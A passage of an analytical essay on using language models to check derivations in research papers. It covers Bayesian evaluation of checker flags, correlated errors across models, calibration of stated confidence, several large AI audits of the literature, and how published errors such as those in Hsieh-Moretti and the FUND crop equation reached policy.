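| 0.1% of steps wrong | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| 5% of steps wrong | 66% | 87% | 41% |
| Recall 50% | 20% | 33% | 19% |
| Recall 95% | 32% | 33% | 2% |
| False-positive rate 0.2% | 79% | 33% | 10% |
| False-positive rate 10% | 7% | 33% | 11% |

The credibility of a flag depends largely on the checker's false-positive rate, which hardly affects a clean report, where recall matters most. Both also depend on how often the derivations being checked contain errors, so a flag from the same checker is much more credible in a hasty first draft than in a derivation that many people have reworked.

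Reporting errors in economics cluster, so errors in real papers are probably not independent. If they cluster, fewer than 33% of papers contain an error, but a paper with one confirmed error is more likely to contain others. An auditor who confirms an error should therefore assume a higher error rate for the rest of that paper and recheck the steps that passed.

The auditor can put measured rates into the same formulas by treating a whole proof as a single step. For *AdvancedMathBench*, experts graded 888 proofs that language models had written for university-level problems. GPT-5.5 accepted 79% of the valid proofs and rejected 73% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones. If a proof has a 33% chance of being invalid, acceptance by GPT-5.5 lowers that chance to 14%, and acceptance by Claude lowers it to 24%. Rejection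 by GPT-5.5 raises it to 63%, and rejection by Claude raises it to 84%. A lenient checker's rejection is therefore stronger evidence of an error than a strict checker's, but its acceptance is weaker evidence that the proof is valid.

### Repeated checks and shared errors

In practice, checkers tend to miss the same errors, so adding a second checker helps less than it would if their misses were independent. Two independent checkers that each miss 25% of errors would together miss only 6.25%. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a number theory paper in which three leading models found no error in 12 rounds of checking. OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes errors and another tests them, then found one while running on an older model. Liu works with the developers of OSVerify and selected the example, so it is weak evidence that OSVerify is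 better in general, but it shows that a dozen checks can all miss the same error.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If two checkers miss fractions *u*₁ and *u*₂ of the errors, the fraction that both miss is

*u*₁*u*₂ + ρ√(*u*₁(1 − *u*₁)*u*₂(1 − *u*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses and is zero if they are independent. The researchers had 15 open-weight models judge simple true-or-false claims, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity as well as from their answers. With one method of reading that activity, ρ was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. At those values, two checkers that each miss 25% of errors together miss 13% or 11%. Two clean reports on the 40-step paper would leave about a 5% chance of an error in either case, compared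 with 3% if the checkers were independent.

Choosing models from different families therefore helps less than one might hope. Using one method of reading the models' activity, Gorbett and colleagues found that it lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

For larger panels, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent votes *k* models are worth:

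*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had a φ of 0.39 and were worth 2.2 votes. With that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. In a similar analysis, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the value of ten open-weight models at about 3.5 votes.

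Kohli's models judged whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority answer from 100 people taken as correct. Whether a step of algebra is wrong is less a matter of opinion, so the correlation between models' errors could be quite different there. Using more capable models may not reduce it, however, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

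Repeated runs of one model tend to make the same errors. *AdvancedMathBench* trained its own proof checker, which caught 77% of invalid proofs in a single pass. When the checker ran eight times on each proof and any one rejection was enough to reject the proof, it caught 85% of invalid proofs and accepted 79% of valid ones, almost as many as in one pass. Eight independent passes would have caught practically every invalid proof and accepted only 19% of valid ones, so the extra passes mostly repeated the first verdict.

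A model is an especially poor check on its own work. In tests on questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that all six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than wrong answers from other models. If a derivation was produced with a language model, the auditor should find out which one and use a different model to check it.

A different kind of check is usually worth more than another model. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues this and cites a system that runs a logic-checking program when five models split three to two. For a routine derivation, a computer algebra system can serve as that check because it does not reason the way a language model does. If a model transcribed the formula, a person still needs to compare the transcription with the original.

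### Whether to trust a stated confidence

Many checkers attach a confidence to each verdict. The confidence is calibrated if, for example, verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Language models' confidence is often poorly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a leading model how likely it was to resolve each of 87 mathematical problems. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved 10% of the problems. The estimates still had some value, because they tended to be higher for the problems it resolved.

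Evidence from grading is mixed on whether a model's stated confidence indicates its accuracy. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), each model reported nearly the same confidence every time, averaging 60 out of 100 for Claude, 88 for Gemini and 77 for GPT. Claude's confidence was unrelated to the size of its marking errors, while Gemini and GPT reported slightly higher confidence when their marks were further off. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found that asking a model for its confidence gave better calibration than the other methods tested, although most of the confidence ratings were near the top of the scale.

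Good calibration can also be misleading. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) compared models' confidence in their own proofs in theoretical computer science with a separate checker's verdicts. Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of only about 2%, but the checker accepted only about 2% of its proofs. A model could get an error that low by assigning every proof a 2% chance of being correct, which wouldn't help distinguish the correct proofs from the incorrect ones.

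Disagreement between repeated runs may be a better guide. *AdvancedMathBench* used it to select plausible but error-prone proofs for experts to grade. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna review each solution to a set of textbook exercises eight times, and accepted the solution only if no review found a substantive error. An auditor can treat a single objection in eight runs as a reason to investigate, although eight clean runs may all have missed the same error.

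An auditor with many flags can still sort them by stated confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) recommends grouping a model's answers by confidence and having people check a sample from each group. If an expert checks 25 randomly chosen "high confidence" flags and confirms 15, the precision in that group is about 60%, regardless of the confidence the checker stated. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be anywhere from 39% to 79%.

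### Testing a flag

An auditor can test a flag in five steps, which go roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Ask for the exact step, the lines it should follow from, and the supposed correction.
2. Look for a counterexample or recompute the result.
3. Confirm the finding by a different method.
4. Work out whether the paper's conclusion changes.
5. Ask the authors.

The exact step that a checker flags matters because the checker can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. In *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs but gave a sound explanation for only 55%. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about a conventional omission, an equivalent formula or a choice of notation. The auditor should therefore check whether a flagged step is false or just brief.

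*Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* (Udell, 2026) suggests a next step: working out a small example for a suspicious equation, or redoing the arithmetic for a suspicious number. In one of Udell's cases, a theorem's conclusion became 0 ≥ 2 on an example with three variables. She rejects a counterexample if it breaks one of the paper's assumptions. In the predator model, a death rate *m* of 1 gives a prey density of −100, which refutes the claim that the formula works for every positive death rate, unless the paper says two pages earlier that *m* is below *e*/*h*. In that case, the counterexample is invalid and the flag is false.

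Bayes' rule shows why the confirmation should come from a different method. Suppose, again with invented rates, that a recomputation confirms 95% of real errors and 5% of false flags. If a flag had a 27% chance of being right, confirmation raises that chance to 88%, and failure to confirm lowers it to 2%. If a model from the same family instead agrees with 90% of real errors and 60% of false flags, its agreement raises the chance only to 36%. Asking the original model whether it is sure is no substitute, since models also change correct answers when challenged.

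A confirmed error may still leave the conclusion intact. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that OSVerify found expert-confirmed mistakes in each of 11 mathematics papers. The main conclusions of all 11 remained valid after revision. To learn whether an applied paper's conclusion survives, an auditor must carry the correction through every later formula and compare the new result with the claim. Udell advises starting from the paper's main claims and asking which check could overturn them, which also keeps an audit from filling with trivial flags.

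The authors may know of an assumption, a unit or a line of code that the paper leaves out. Pütz and Bruns ruled out many false flags in economics partly by asking authors. A useful query contains the quoted step, the recomputation and one specific question. Udell recommends letting authors add context or corrections before any finding circulates. If they don't reply, the auditor can report the discrepancy with the evidence and say that the authors have not responded.

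### When the reference is wrong

A flag often rests on a comparison with a reference, such as a textbook formula, an earlier paper or an expert's answer, and the reference may be wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, with answers supplied by experts. A typical problem would take a specialist about a day or less. The team first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems, then went back to the experts and found subtle errors in their solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answers to those problems were right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

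The team found these errors because Astra disagreed with the reference. If Astra had made the same mistake as the expert, the answers would have matched and nobody would have checked. The problems also asked Astra to calculate an answer rather than find an error in somebody else's derivation, but most of them applied known techniques to a new case, as many routine derivations do.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review 308 apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks. They traced 194 to flawed questions or reference answers and 95 to graders that rejected a correct answer. Only 19 were actual model errors. One grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was the equivalent √6*P*/18. Another question did not specify which of two standard conventions it used, and the two give answers that differ by a factor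 of four. An applied paper that doesn't specify whether its sample size is for a one-sided or two-sided test can cause the same kind of dispute.

The 194 do not mean that most reference answers are wrong, because on four of the benchmarks the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. A strong model is especially likely to "fail" a question whose reference is wrong. For example, suppose 10% of reference answers are wrong, and a checker and the reference never make the same mistake. A checker that is wrong 40% of the time is right in only 13% of its disagreements with the reference, while one that is wrong 2% of the time is right in 83% of them.

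Unanimous disagreement with a reference is a particularly strong reason to check the reference. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven multiple-choice questions on which at least 36 of 37 models had chosen the same "wrong" answer. In six, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But all the models had also failed many other questions, for which the key was usually right. An auditor should therefore rework both the paper's step and the reference before deciding which is wrong.

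### Testing a clean report

A clean report covers only what the checker examined. The auditor should list the equations, conditions and printed numbers the checker examined, the model and prompt, and any calculations the checker ran. The auditor should also list what the checker accepted without checking, such as figures, code and values from other papers. If the checker examined only 30 of the 40 steps in the illustrative paper, the chance of a remaining error is 16% instead of 10%.

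The auditor can then estimate the checker's recall by planting errors in copies of the same paper and running the check again with the same settings. If the checker finds 15 of 20, its estimated recall is 75%, but with so few errors the true figure could be from 51% to 91%. The chance of an error after a clean report on all 40 steps would be between about 4% and 18%, so a single figure of 10% would be too precise.

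It is better to write at least some of the planted errors by hand. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that models graded solutions to competition problems less accurately when people had written the planted errors than when a language model had. The set should also include mistakes that models tend to make. Ansari and colleagues found that, on physics questions, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly overlooked special cases that the question allowed, and copied a minus sign from a paper about a related but different quantity.

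A checker can also be tested without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask a model separately about a claim and its opposite. If it accepts both, it must be wrong about at least one. For the predator model, the two claims could be that the steady prey density rises with handling time and that it falls. A checker that accepts both is unreliable on this formula, and its clean report deserves little weight. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a checker that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one also passes.

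## Large AI audits of the literature and what inspection found

Language models review papers so cheaply that since late 2025 several groups have run one over hundreds or thousands of published papers and announced how many errors it found. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (August 2026) described the technology as adept at finding faults in decades-old papers. Most of the announced totals count possible errors flagged by the model, and people have checked only a small share of them. The audits also differ in what they count as an error. Nearly all the audited papers come from machine learning, pure mathematics and astrophysics.

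### Machine-learning papers

In December 2025, Bianchi and colleagues published an audit of 2,500 papers drawn at random from two leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. One run of GPT-5 looked for mistakes, a second run removed those it classified as false positives, and a smaller model sorted the rest by type. The instructions limited the models to objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a contradiction between the text and a table, and excluded novelty, writing and experimental design.

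The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. It classed 54% of the mistakes as mathematical, or about 2.5 per paper. This category includes typos in equations, so it is not a count of wrong derivations.

The researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 as real, a precision of 83%. But they were judging their own checker, and they chose the 60 papers from those with at least one flag marked as potentially substantive. Precision may be different in the other papers, which made up nearly three quarters of the 2,500.

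If 83% of the flags are real mistakes across all the papers, the average of 4.7 flags per paper amounts to about 3.9 real mistakes. But the checker found only 60% of the 90 mistakes that the researchers planted in copies of five of their own papers, and 67% of the mathematical ones. At that 60% rate, a paper with 3.9 mistakes found would contain about 6.5. This estimate is rough because it relies on planted mistakes, but it suggests that the published average of 4.7 is not too high.

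Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. One of the worst was in a paper on control, where an invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results. The paper tried to use data from randomly chosen actions to bound the error of a policy that always picks one particular action. It divided the policy's probability density by that of the random choice. But a policy that always picks the same action from a continuous range has no density, so the ratio does not exist.

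Another paper assumed that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite. A matrix *M* is positive semidefinite if *x*ᵀ*Mx* is never negative for any vector *x*. The assumption is false. Let *A* have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and let *B* have the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). Then *x*ᵀ*Ax* = *x*₁² and *x*ᵀ*Bx* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)² are never negative, but *x*ᵀ*ABx* = *x*₁(*x*₁ + *x*₂) is −1 at *x* = (1, −2). The checker rated this mistake minor and the human reviewer rated it substantive. The right rating depends on how the paper uses the product. The product's eigenvalues are never negative, so a result that needs only the eigenvalues would still hold.

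The false positives came mainly from unusual notation and faulty text conversion. In one paper the conversion dropped a square root, turning a correct rate of 1/√*n* into 1/*n*, which the checker flagged. In another, the checker misread the indentation of an algorithm and attached an "else" to the wrong "if". A third paper used *Z* for a list of probabilities and defined it precisely, but the checker flagged it, probably because most authors use *p*.

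According to the abstract, the checker can also propose correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identifies. That figure is the share of its proposed fixes that were correct (157 of 207). It proposed no fix for another 33 confirmed mistakes, so it proposed correct fixes for 157 of 240, or 65%.

The average number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices could explain some of this, but the number also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that mistakes are becoming more common. Authors may also be fitting more mathematics into ten pages, which would create more opportunities for mistakes even if they are no more careless.

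### Medicine and policy research

The paper by Bianchi and colleagues mentions a similar audit in which Rohaid Ali and Fatima Mirza used language models to look for mathematical errors in 120 neurosurgery papers. It cites the audit as a manuscript in preparation, "Large language models as mathematical spell check for surgical literature", and gives no results. A human-checked error rate from that sample would be more useful to someone auditing medical papers than any rate from machine learning papers.

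In *Verifying the Verifiers*, University of Zurich economists Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) test checkers for a project that uses AI to write policy evaluations. They have applied such checkers to the project's first 1,000 papers. They classify errors with a codebook and measure the share of known errors that each checker finds. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, compared with around 30% for the first reasoning models about eighteen months earlier. In July, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

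The 99% applies to papers with a single known error. The researchers measured precision with an older model, Codex 5.5, so there is no precision figure to accompany the record recall. GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably the same model without the programming tools, found only about 54% of the issues in MathErrataBench, the collection of corrected mathematics preprints. A checker's 99% on AI-written evaluations therefore does not reliably predict how well it would check a published cost estimate.

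### Counterexamples to theorems

Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, and the MathArena team searched for false theorems by having GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from 793 arXiv papers and look for an explicit counterexample to each. The mathematicians' blog Proofs and Prompts summarized the search in *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), which sorts the papers into four groups. The groups include major errors, where a central claim needs reworking; minor errors, which have a simple repair; and "edge" findings, where the theorem fails if read literally but its intent is clear.

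| Finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The model reported a counterexample in 64% of the older papers, but an error that needed repair in only 36%. A search for counterexamples cannot find a faulty proof of a true theorem, such as Kocherlakota's, so the 36% does not measure how often derivations are wrong. Gehrunger writes that each counterexample "was then verified" but does not say whether people or models verified it.

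The drop in major errors is less certain than it looks from the percentages, because the later figure of 1.46% is only two of 137 papers. The true rate for the later period could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5.2%. If the rate had not changed, chance would produce a drop this large about 2% of the time. The evidence is much stronger for the drop in minor errors and for the rise in papers with no counterexample, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference between the two samples.

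Gehrunger thinks the error rate probably fell because some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Many colleagues have told him privately that they do this. The share of papers with a minor or major error fell from 36.4% to 17.5%, a drop of 52%. To account for the whole drop, at least 52% of the later authors would have to have run a check before posting if it catches every such error, or at least 74% if it catches 70% of them. Just over a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged using AI in those two months, so most of the checking would have to be undisclosed. That is possible, since authors may not think a check is worth mentioning.

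He also suggests that recent papers are partly AI-generated, and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument. In that case, some errors are still there but have become harder for the model to detect.

Contamination could have raised the count for the older papers, since some had been public for well over a year, but the later papers had hardly any time to receive a correction.

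The mix of subjects may also have changed, which would affect the overall error rate because rates vary between fields. *From Euler to Today* (2025), an automated audit of more than 37,000 mathematics papers, reports an error rate of 9.6% in numerical analysis and 6.5% in geometric topology. But even a complete switch from numerical analysis to geometric topology would lower the rate by only about a third, so a change of subjects probably does not explain a drop of half.

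AI checking by authors is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the fall, but these counts can't confirm it. A better test would be to ask authors with papers from the same month whether they had run a check, then compare the error rates of the checked and unchecked papers.

If reported errors fell because authors checked their own papers, the fall overstates the improvement. Suppose 100 papers contain an error and a model can detect 70 of them. If every author runs that model and fixes what it finds, an audit with the same model will report no errors, but 30 papers will still be wrong. Measuring the real change requires a checker that the authors did not use, or experts who rework a sample from each period.

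### The astrophysics audit

In November 2026, Casey Handmer, a physicist and entrepreneur, announced on X that an audit with Claude Opus 5.5 had found nearly 1,000 major errors in astrophysics papers. The project's website lists 872. Handmer said the project had indexed about 150,000 papers and "audited 50,000 for issues", and that most of the errors were still uncorrected.

*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) compared this announcement with the website. Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers at a research institute for AI and cosmology, found that the great majority of the papers had received only a shallow screening. The program had searched 50,269 papers for signs of paper mills (businesses that sell fake research), leftover chatbot phrases, text shared with other papers, retractions and forgotten notes such as "TODO", and had found very little. Claude had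 checked only 659 papers in detail, starting with the 200 most cited and adding 459 in a later pass, and all 872 flags came from those.

The headline is therefore misleading. The detailed check covered only 1.3% of the 50,000 papers, though the headline suggests that the science in all of them was checked. The model reported 1.3 major errors for every paper it read closely, far more than the roughly one per 57 papers that the headline suggests. If those flags were right, the most influential papers in the field would contain far more errors than readers of the headline would expect. A rate that high should have prompted the project to check the flags before announcing them.

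Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, examined several flags on papers he knew. The first on the list concerns a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues, who simulated how the share of heavy elements in galaxies depends on their mass. Astronomers estimate that share from a galaxy's light, using calibration formulas that can give different answers. According to the flag, the simulation's agreement with observations over cosmic time depended on mixing calibrations.

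Torrey thought the claim of agreement was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. He did not consider it an error, "let alone a moderate one". The audit's proposed correction was not a full sentence and was barely readable. It also relied too heavily on one calibration, which astronomers generally avoid because each calibration is uncertain. Torrey is an author of one of the papers that the audit lists as critical of the 2015 claim, so he had no obvious reason to defend it.

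Recomputation cannot settle a dispute like this, because it is about how strongly the authors may describe imperfect evidence. Bianchi and colleagues instructed their checker to leave out such judgements. That probably made its flags easier to confirm, but it also meant ignoring some of the ways a paper can mislead.

The fourth flag is closer to a routine derivation. In a 2018 paper on simulating supernovae, Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues claim to conserve momentum exactly. According to the flag, a correction they apply to each neighbouring region of gas breaks this conservation. A star that explodes at rest pushes gas in all directions, and the pushes must add up to zero. Suppose two regions on opposite sides receive +1 and −1. If the program multiplies both by 2, the total is still zero, but if it multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 3, the total is −1. Whether this refutes the paper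 depends on the factors the program uses and on whether the claim of exact conservation applies before or after the multiplication. A checker must therefore identify which step the claim refers to before adding up the momentum.

Durrett concludes that many of the 872 flags are errors by the AI, and that experts could spot them quickly. He supports using AI to correct the literature, but says this project has instead made people spend time correcting the AI. The flags Torrey examined are too few, and not random enough, to estimate the whole list's precision. Handmer's project could have estimated it to within about 14 percentage points before the announcement by having experts check 50 randomly chosen flags.

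Models do much better on physics benchmarks, where most of the apparent errors that Ansari and colleagues reviewed came from faults in the benchmarks. Correcting these faults raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on one set of problems from 47.3% to 78.7%. Those problems had definite answers that the model had to calculate. A model can be excellent at such calculations and still be unreliable at judging whether a paper describes its evidence fairly.

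### Formal Papers

Google DeepMind's Formal Papers, released in December 2026, is larger than any of these audits except *From Euler to Today*. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) describes 42 repositories. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) that Gemini 4 translated about 28,000 papers in mathematics and computer science into nearly 240,000 Lean files. (One sentence of the article mistakenly gives the number of papers as 280 million.) More than half of the papers date from 2024 to 2026. Some repositories are for earlier centuries, but most of those for the oldest periods are still empty.

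A key claim is labelled as disproved in 1,109 of the records, or about 4% of the papers. This is close to the 5.95% in Gehrunger's older sample, but the similarity is weak confirmation because an unknown number of the 1,109 may be mistranslations. 新智元 notes the repository's warning that a mismatch does not mean the original paper is wrong. If the translation left out a condition stated elsewhere in the paper, such as *m* < *e*/*h* in the predator model, the disproof is valid for the Lean statement but irrelevant to the paper.

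Google DeepMind states on the project's website that Lean's kernel has checked the files and that none of them uses `sorry`. It describes three other things as experimental and in need of human verification: statement faithfulness, the wording of major theorems that the papers cite from elsewhere, and the remarks about each formalisation. The wording of cited theorems matters because a proof that relies on a misstated theorem can reach a false conclusion without any invalid step. A person also still has to verify any remark that a paper contains an error.

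The records also carry the labels "agent-reviewed", meaning that an AI agent reviewed the translation, and "not-contacted", meaning that nobody has yet contacted the paper's authors. An author could therefore learn from a stranger that a public Google repository lists one of their theorems as disproved.

### Five flags, all confirmed

In a much smaller audit, described in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas of mathematics. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them. He checked each flag himself and confirmed all five, including some counterexamples to published theorems.

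One of the five was his own 2023 paper on symmetries in algebra. He had long wondered whether a subtle calculation in its last section was right. According to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, the proof of one theorem described certain functions incorrectly, but the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had independently noticed the same mistake a few months earlier.

Five successes out of five are consistent with a true precision as low as 48%, so this result doesn't prove that his method is better than the one Bianchi and colleagues used. His method does have practical advantages. He knew the subject of every paper, and he published nothing about a flag until he had confirmed it. He also says that a specific flag is quick to test. He can check an explanation of why a lemma fails for *n* = 2 in a few minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. He does not know how many mistakes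 the AI missed.

| Audit | Papers checked in detail | What the model reported | Who checked the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 2,500 | About 11,650 flags | The researchers checked 316 and confirmed 263 |
| Gehrunger | 793 | Counterexamples in 476 papers | Not specified |
| Handmer | 659 | 872 flags | Outside critics examined a few |
| Formal Papers | About 28,000 | 1,109 records of a disproved claim | An AI agent |
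| Castillo-Ramirez | A few dozen | Mistakes in 5 papers | He confirmed all 5 |

### Who pays for false flags

Flags cost much less to produce than to check. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues built costs less than 50 cents per paper, or less than $1,250 for all 2,500 papers. If an expert needs 15 minutes per flag, a figure assumed here for illustration, checking all 11,650 flags would take about 2,900 hours, including almost 500 hours on false flags. The gap is growing because the cost of using models is falling much faster than the cost of experts' time. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the lowest price of finding half of the known errors fell roughly 90-fold in a year.

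Castillo-Ramirez checked all of his flags, and Bianchi and colleagues checked a sample of theirs. They also published their results mainly as averages, which don't single out particular authors. Handmer's project published a list of named papers, and Torrey and Durrett spent their own time checking flags that somebody else had produced. Researchers whose papers are listed must either do the same or leave the accusation unanswered. The problem is worse for audits of old papers, because authors who have died or left research cannot respond.

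Auditors can spare others most of these burdens by publishing only confirmed flags or by sending unconfirmed ones privately to the authors. If there are too many flags to confirm, checking a random sample at least shows readers how far to trust the rest.

Castillo-Ramirez suggests that journals offer an AI check when authors submit a paper, and that referees examine any concrete objections. This would catch errors before anyone relies on them, but it would leave referees, who are usually unpaid, to reject the false objections. Journals could reduce that work by letting authors answer the objections first.

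He also proposes a public record, linked to each paper, of reported mistakes and whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. The record would be most useful if it also kept the flags that experts had rejected, with their reasons. Otherwise the next audit may raise the same false flags, and the authors will have to answer them again.

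## How a wrong verification can reach policy

Mathematical errors in published papers have reached policy documents, sometimes years after somebody corrected them. The three errors described below got into print before language models could check a paper, so they show only how errors spread and how long they last. The effect of an AI check that misses an error has to be inferred from these cases and from experiments on how people use automated advice.

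### The cost of housing restrictions

Hsieh and Moretti (2019), in *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, estimated how much the American economy loses because strict building rules keep workers out of its most productive cities. According to the abstract, the rules lowered US growth by 36% from 1964 to 2009. Their earlier working paper put the loss at more than 50%. The 36% comes from a calculation in which New York, San Francisco and San Jose adopt the building rules of the median city, which raises annual growth from 0.795% to 1.084% and GDP in 2009 by 3.7%.

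The growth rates and the 3.7% are inconsistent. Over 45 years, the faster growth adds up to

(1.01084/1.00795)⁴⁵ ≈ 1.14,

which is a gain of 14%. The economist Bryan Caplan noticed this in 2021, two years after publication, and describes it in Bet On It's *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation*. In a second version of the calculation, which lets workers move freely, GDP should have risen by 36% instead of 8.9%. Caplan also found a footnote that gave 8.9% of $14.5 trillion as $1.95 trillion, when it is $1.29 trillion. Hsieh and Moretti confirmed the mistakes by email. Hsieh explained that the referees had asked for changes to the text, which the authors had then made inconsistently. (Caplan's own correction contains a slip. He left an exponent out of the formula for the 14%, and as printed it gives 61%.)

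Caplan's corrections made the effect larger, but a later correction nearly eliminated it. *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation* (Greaney 2026), a comment in the same journal, reported errors in the original paper's code. When Greaney ran the experiment correctly, looser building rules lowered output. He traced this odd result to the unit chosen for population, which should not affect the outcome.

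In the model, the rent in a city is *P* = *cL*^γ, where *L* is the number of workers, γ measures how steeply rents rise as a city grows, and *c* is a constant fitted to the city. Looser building rules reduce γ. Suppose a city has 5 million of a country's 100 million workers, and deregulation cuts γ from 0.8 to 0.4 while *c* stays the same. Before anyone moves, the rent is multiplied by *L*^(−0.4). If *L* counts workers in millions, it is 5 and the rent falls by 47%. If *L* is the city's share of all workers, it is 0.05 and the rent more than triples. Hsieh and Moretti set the total population to one, so their *L* is a share. That would explain why deregulation drove workers away from the productive cities once the code was corrected.

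A strict unit check would have exposed the problem. For *P* to be in dollars, *c* must be in dollars per worker to the power γ, so it cannot keep its value when γ changes. In the lecture notes *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, Takahashi (2025) works through the algebra for a whole country and shows that the unit cancels only if γ is the same in every city. He also explains Greaney's repair, which amounts to dividing each city's population by its 1970 population, making *L* a pure number. With this change, the same deregulation cuts the rent by 7% in a city that has grown by 20% since 1970.

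With this repair, Greaney estimates a gain in GDP of at most about a hundredth of the published one. The housing researcher Salim Furth, in Market Urbanism's *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?* (2023), gives the figure from an early version as 0.02%. Hsieh's referee report on the criticism, which Caplan published in Bet On It's *hsieh replies to greaney*, was negative. In Furth's summary, Hsieh objected that Greaney ignored economy-wide adjustments that make the scale irrelevant. Takahashi's algebra lets wages and rents adjust in every city and the unit still does not cancel, so Greaney appears to be right that the scale matters. The 0.02% is less certain because it depends on his replacement formula.

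Greaney's notes were public by November 2023, and the journal published his comment in 2026. In April 2026, the White House's *Protecting and Rebuilding the American Dream of Homeownership*, a chapter of the annual Economic Report of the President, cited Hsieh and Moretti for the claim that housing regulation had reduced GDP "by a cumulative 36 percent". No version of the paper supports this. The 36% in the abstract refers to the growth rate, and the corresponding gain in GDP is 3.7% as printed, 14% after Caplan's correction and close to zero after Greaney's. The only 36% gain in GDP is Caplan's figure for the case in which workers move freely. Even in that case, the rules reduce GDP by 26%, because the 36% is measured relative to the smaller GDP with the rules in place.

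The error does little damage to the chapter itself, because its main estimate, that regulation acts like a 42% tax on new housing, comes from a separate calculation. But a reader who looks up what that tax costs the country will find an incorrect number.

### A denominator that can reach zero

The social cost of carbon is the damage, in money, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The US government has had to include it in federal cost-benefit analyses since 2008 (Howard 2014). A government working group set the first official central value at $21 a ton by averaging estimates from three models with equal weight. One was FUND, developed by the economists Richard Tol and David Anthoff. Ackerman and Munitz (2011), in *Climate damages in the FUND model*, found that FUND's estimate was only $6, partly because it projected that warming would benefit farming.

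They also found a fault in the equation for crop yields. FUND describes the effect of warming on yields with a parabola. The effect is zero at no warming, peaks at an optimum *T*ₒ, and equals a benchmark value *A* at 3.2 degrees. The only parabola that meets these requirements is

*A*(*T*² − 2*T*ₒ*T*)/(10.24 − 6.4*T*ₒ),

where *T* is the warming in degrees and 10.24 is 3.2². The denominator is zero when *T*ₒ is 1.6. The reason is easy to see without algebra. A parabola that starts at zero and peaks at 1.6 degrees is back at zero at 3.2 degrees, so it cannot also equal *A* there.

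An optimum of exactly 1.6 rarely occurs, but values close to it also cause trouble. At two degrees of warming, the formula gives −37*A* if the optimum is 1.59 and +38*A* if it is 1.61. To allow for uncertainty, the modellers ran FUND thousands of times with optima drawn at random from a bell curve, and averaged the results. If the curve includes 1.6, the average never converges, because further runs keep adding rare but enormous values of either sign. The paper needed a condition like *e* > *mh* in the predator model, but did not have one. A proof in Lean would have required such a condition, since the denominator cannot otherwise be proved nonzero. A test at a few ordinary values of the optimum would probably have missed the problem.

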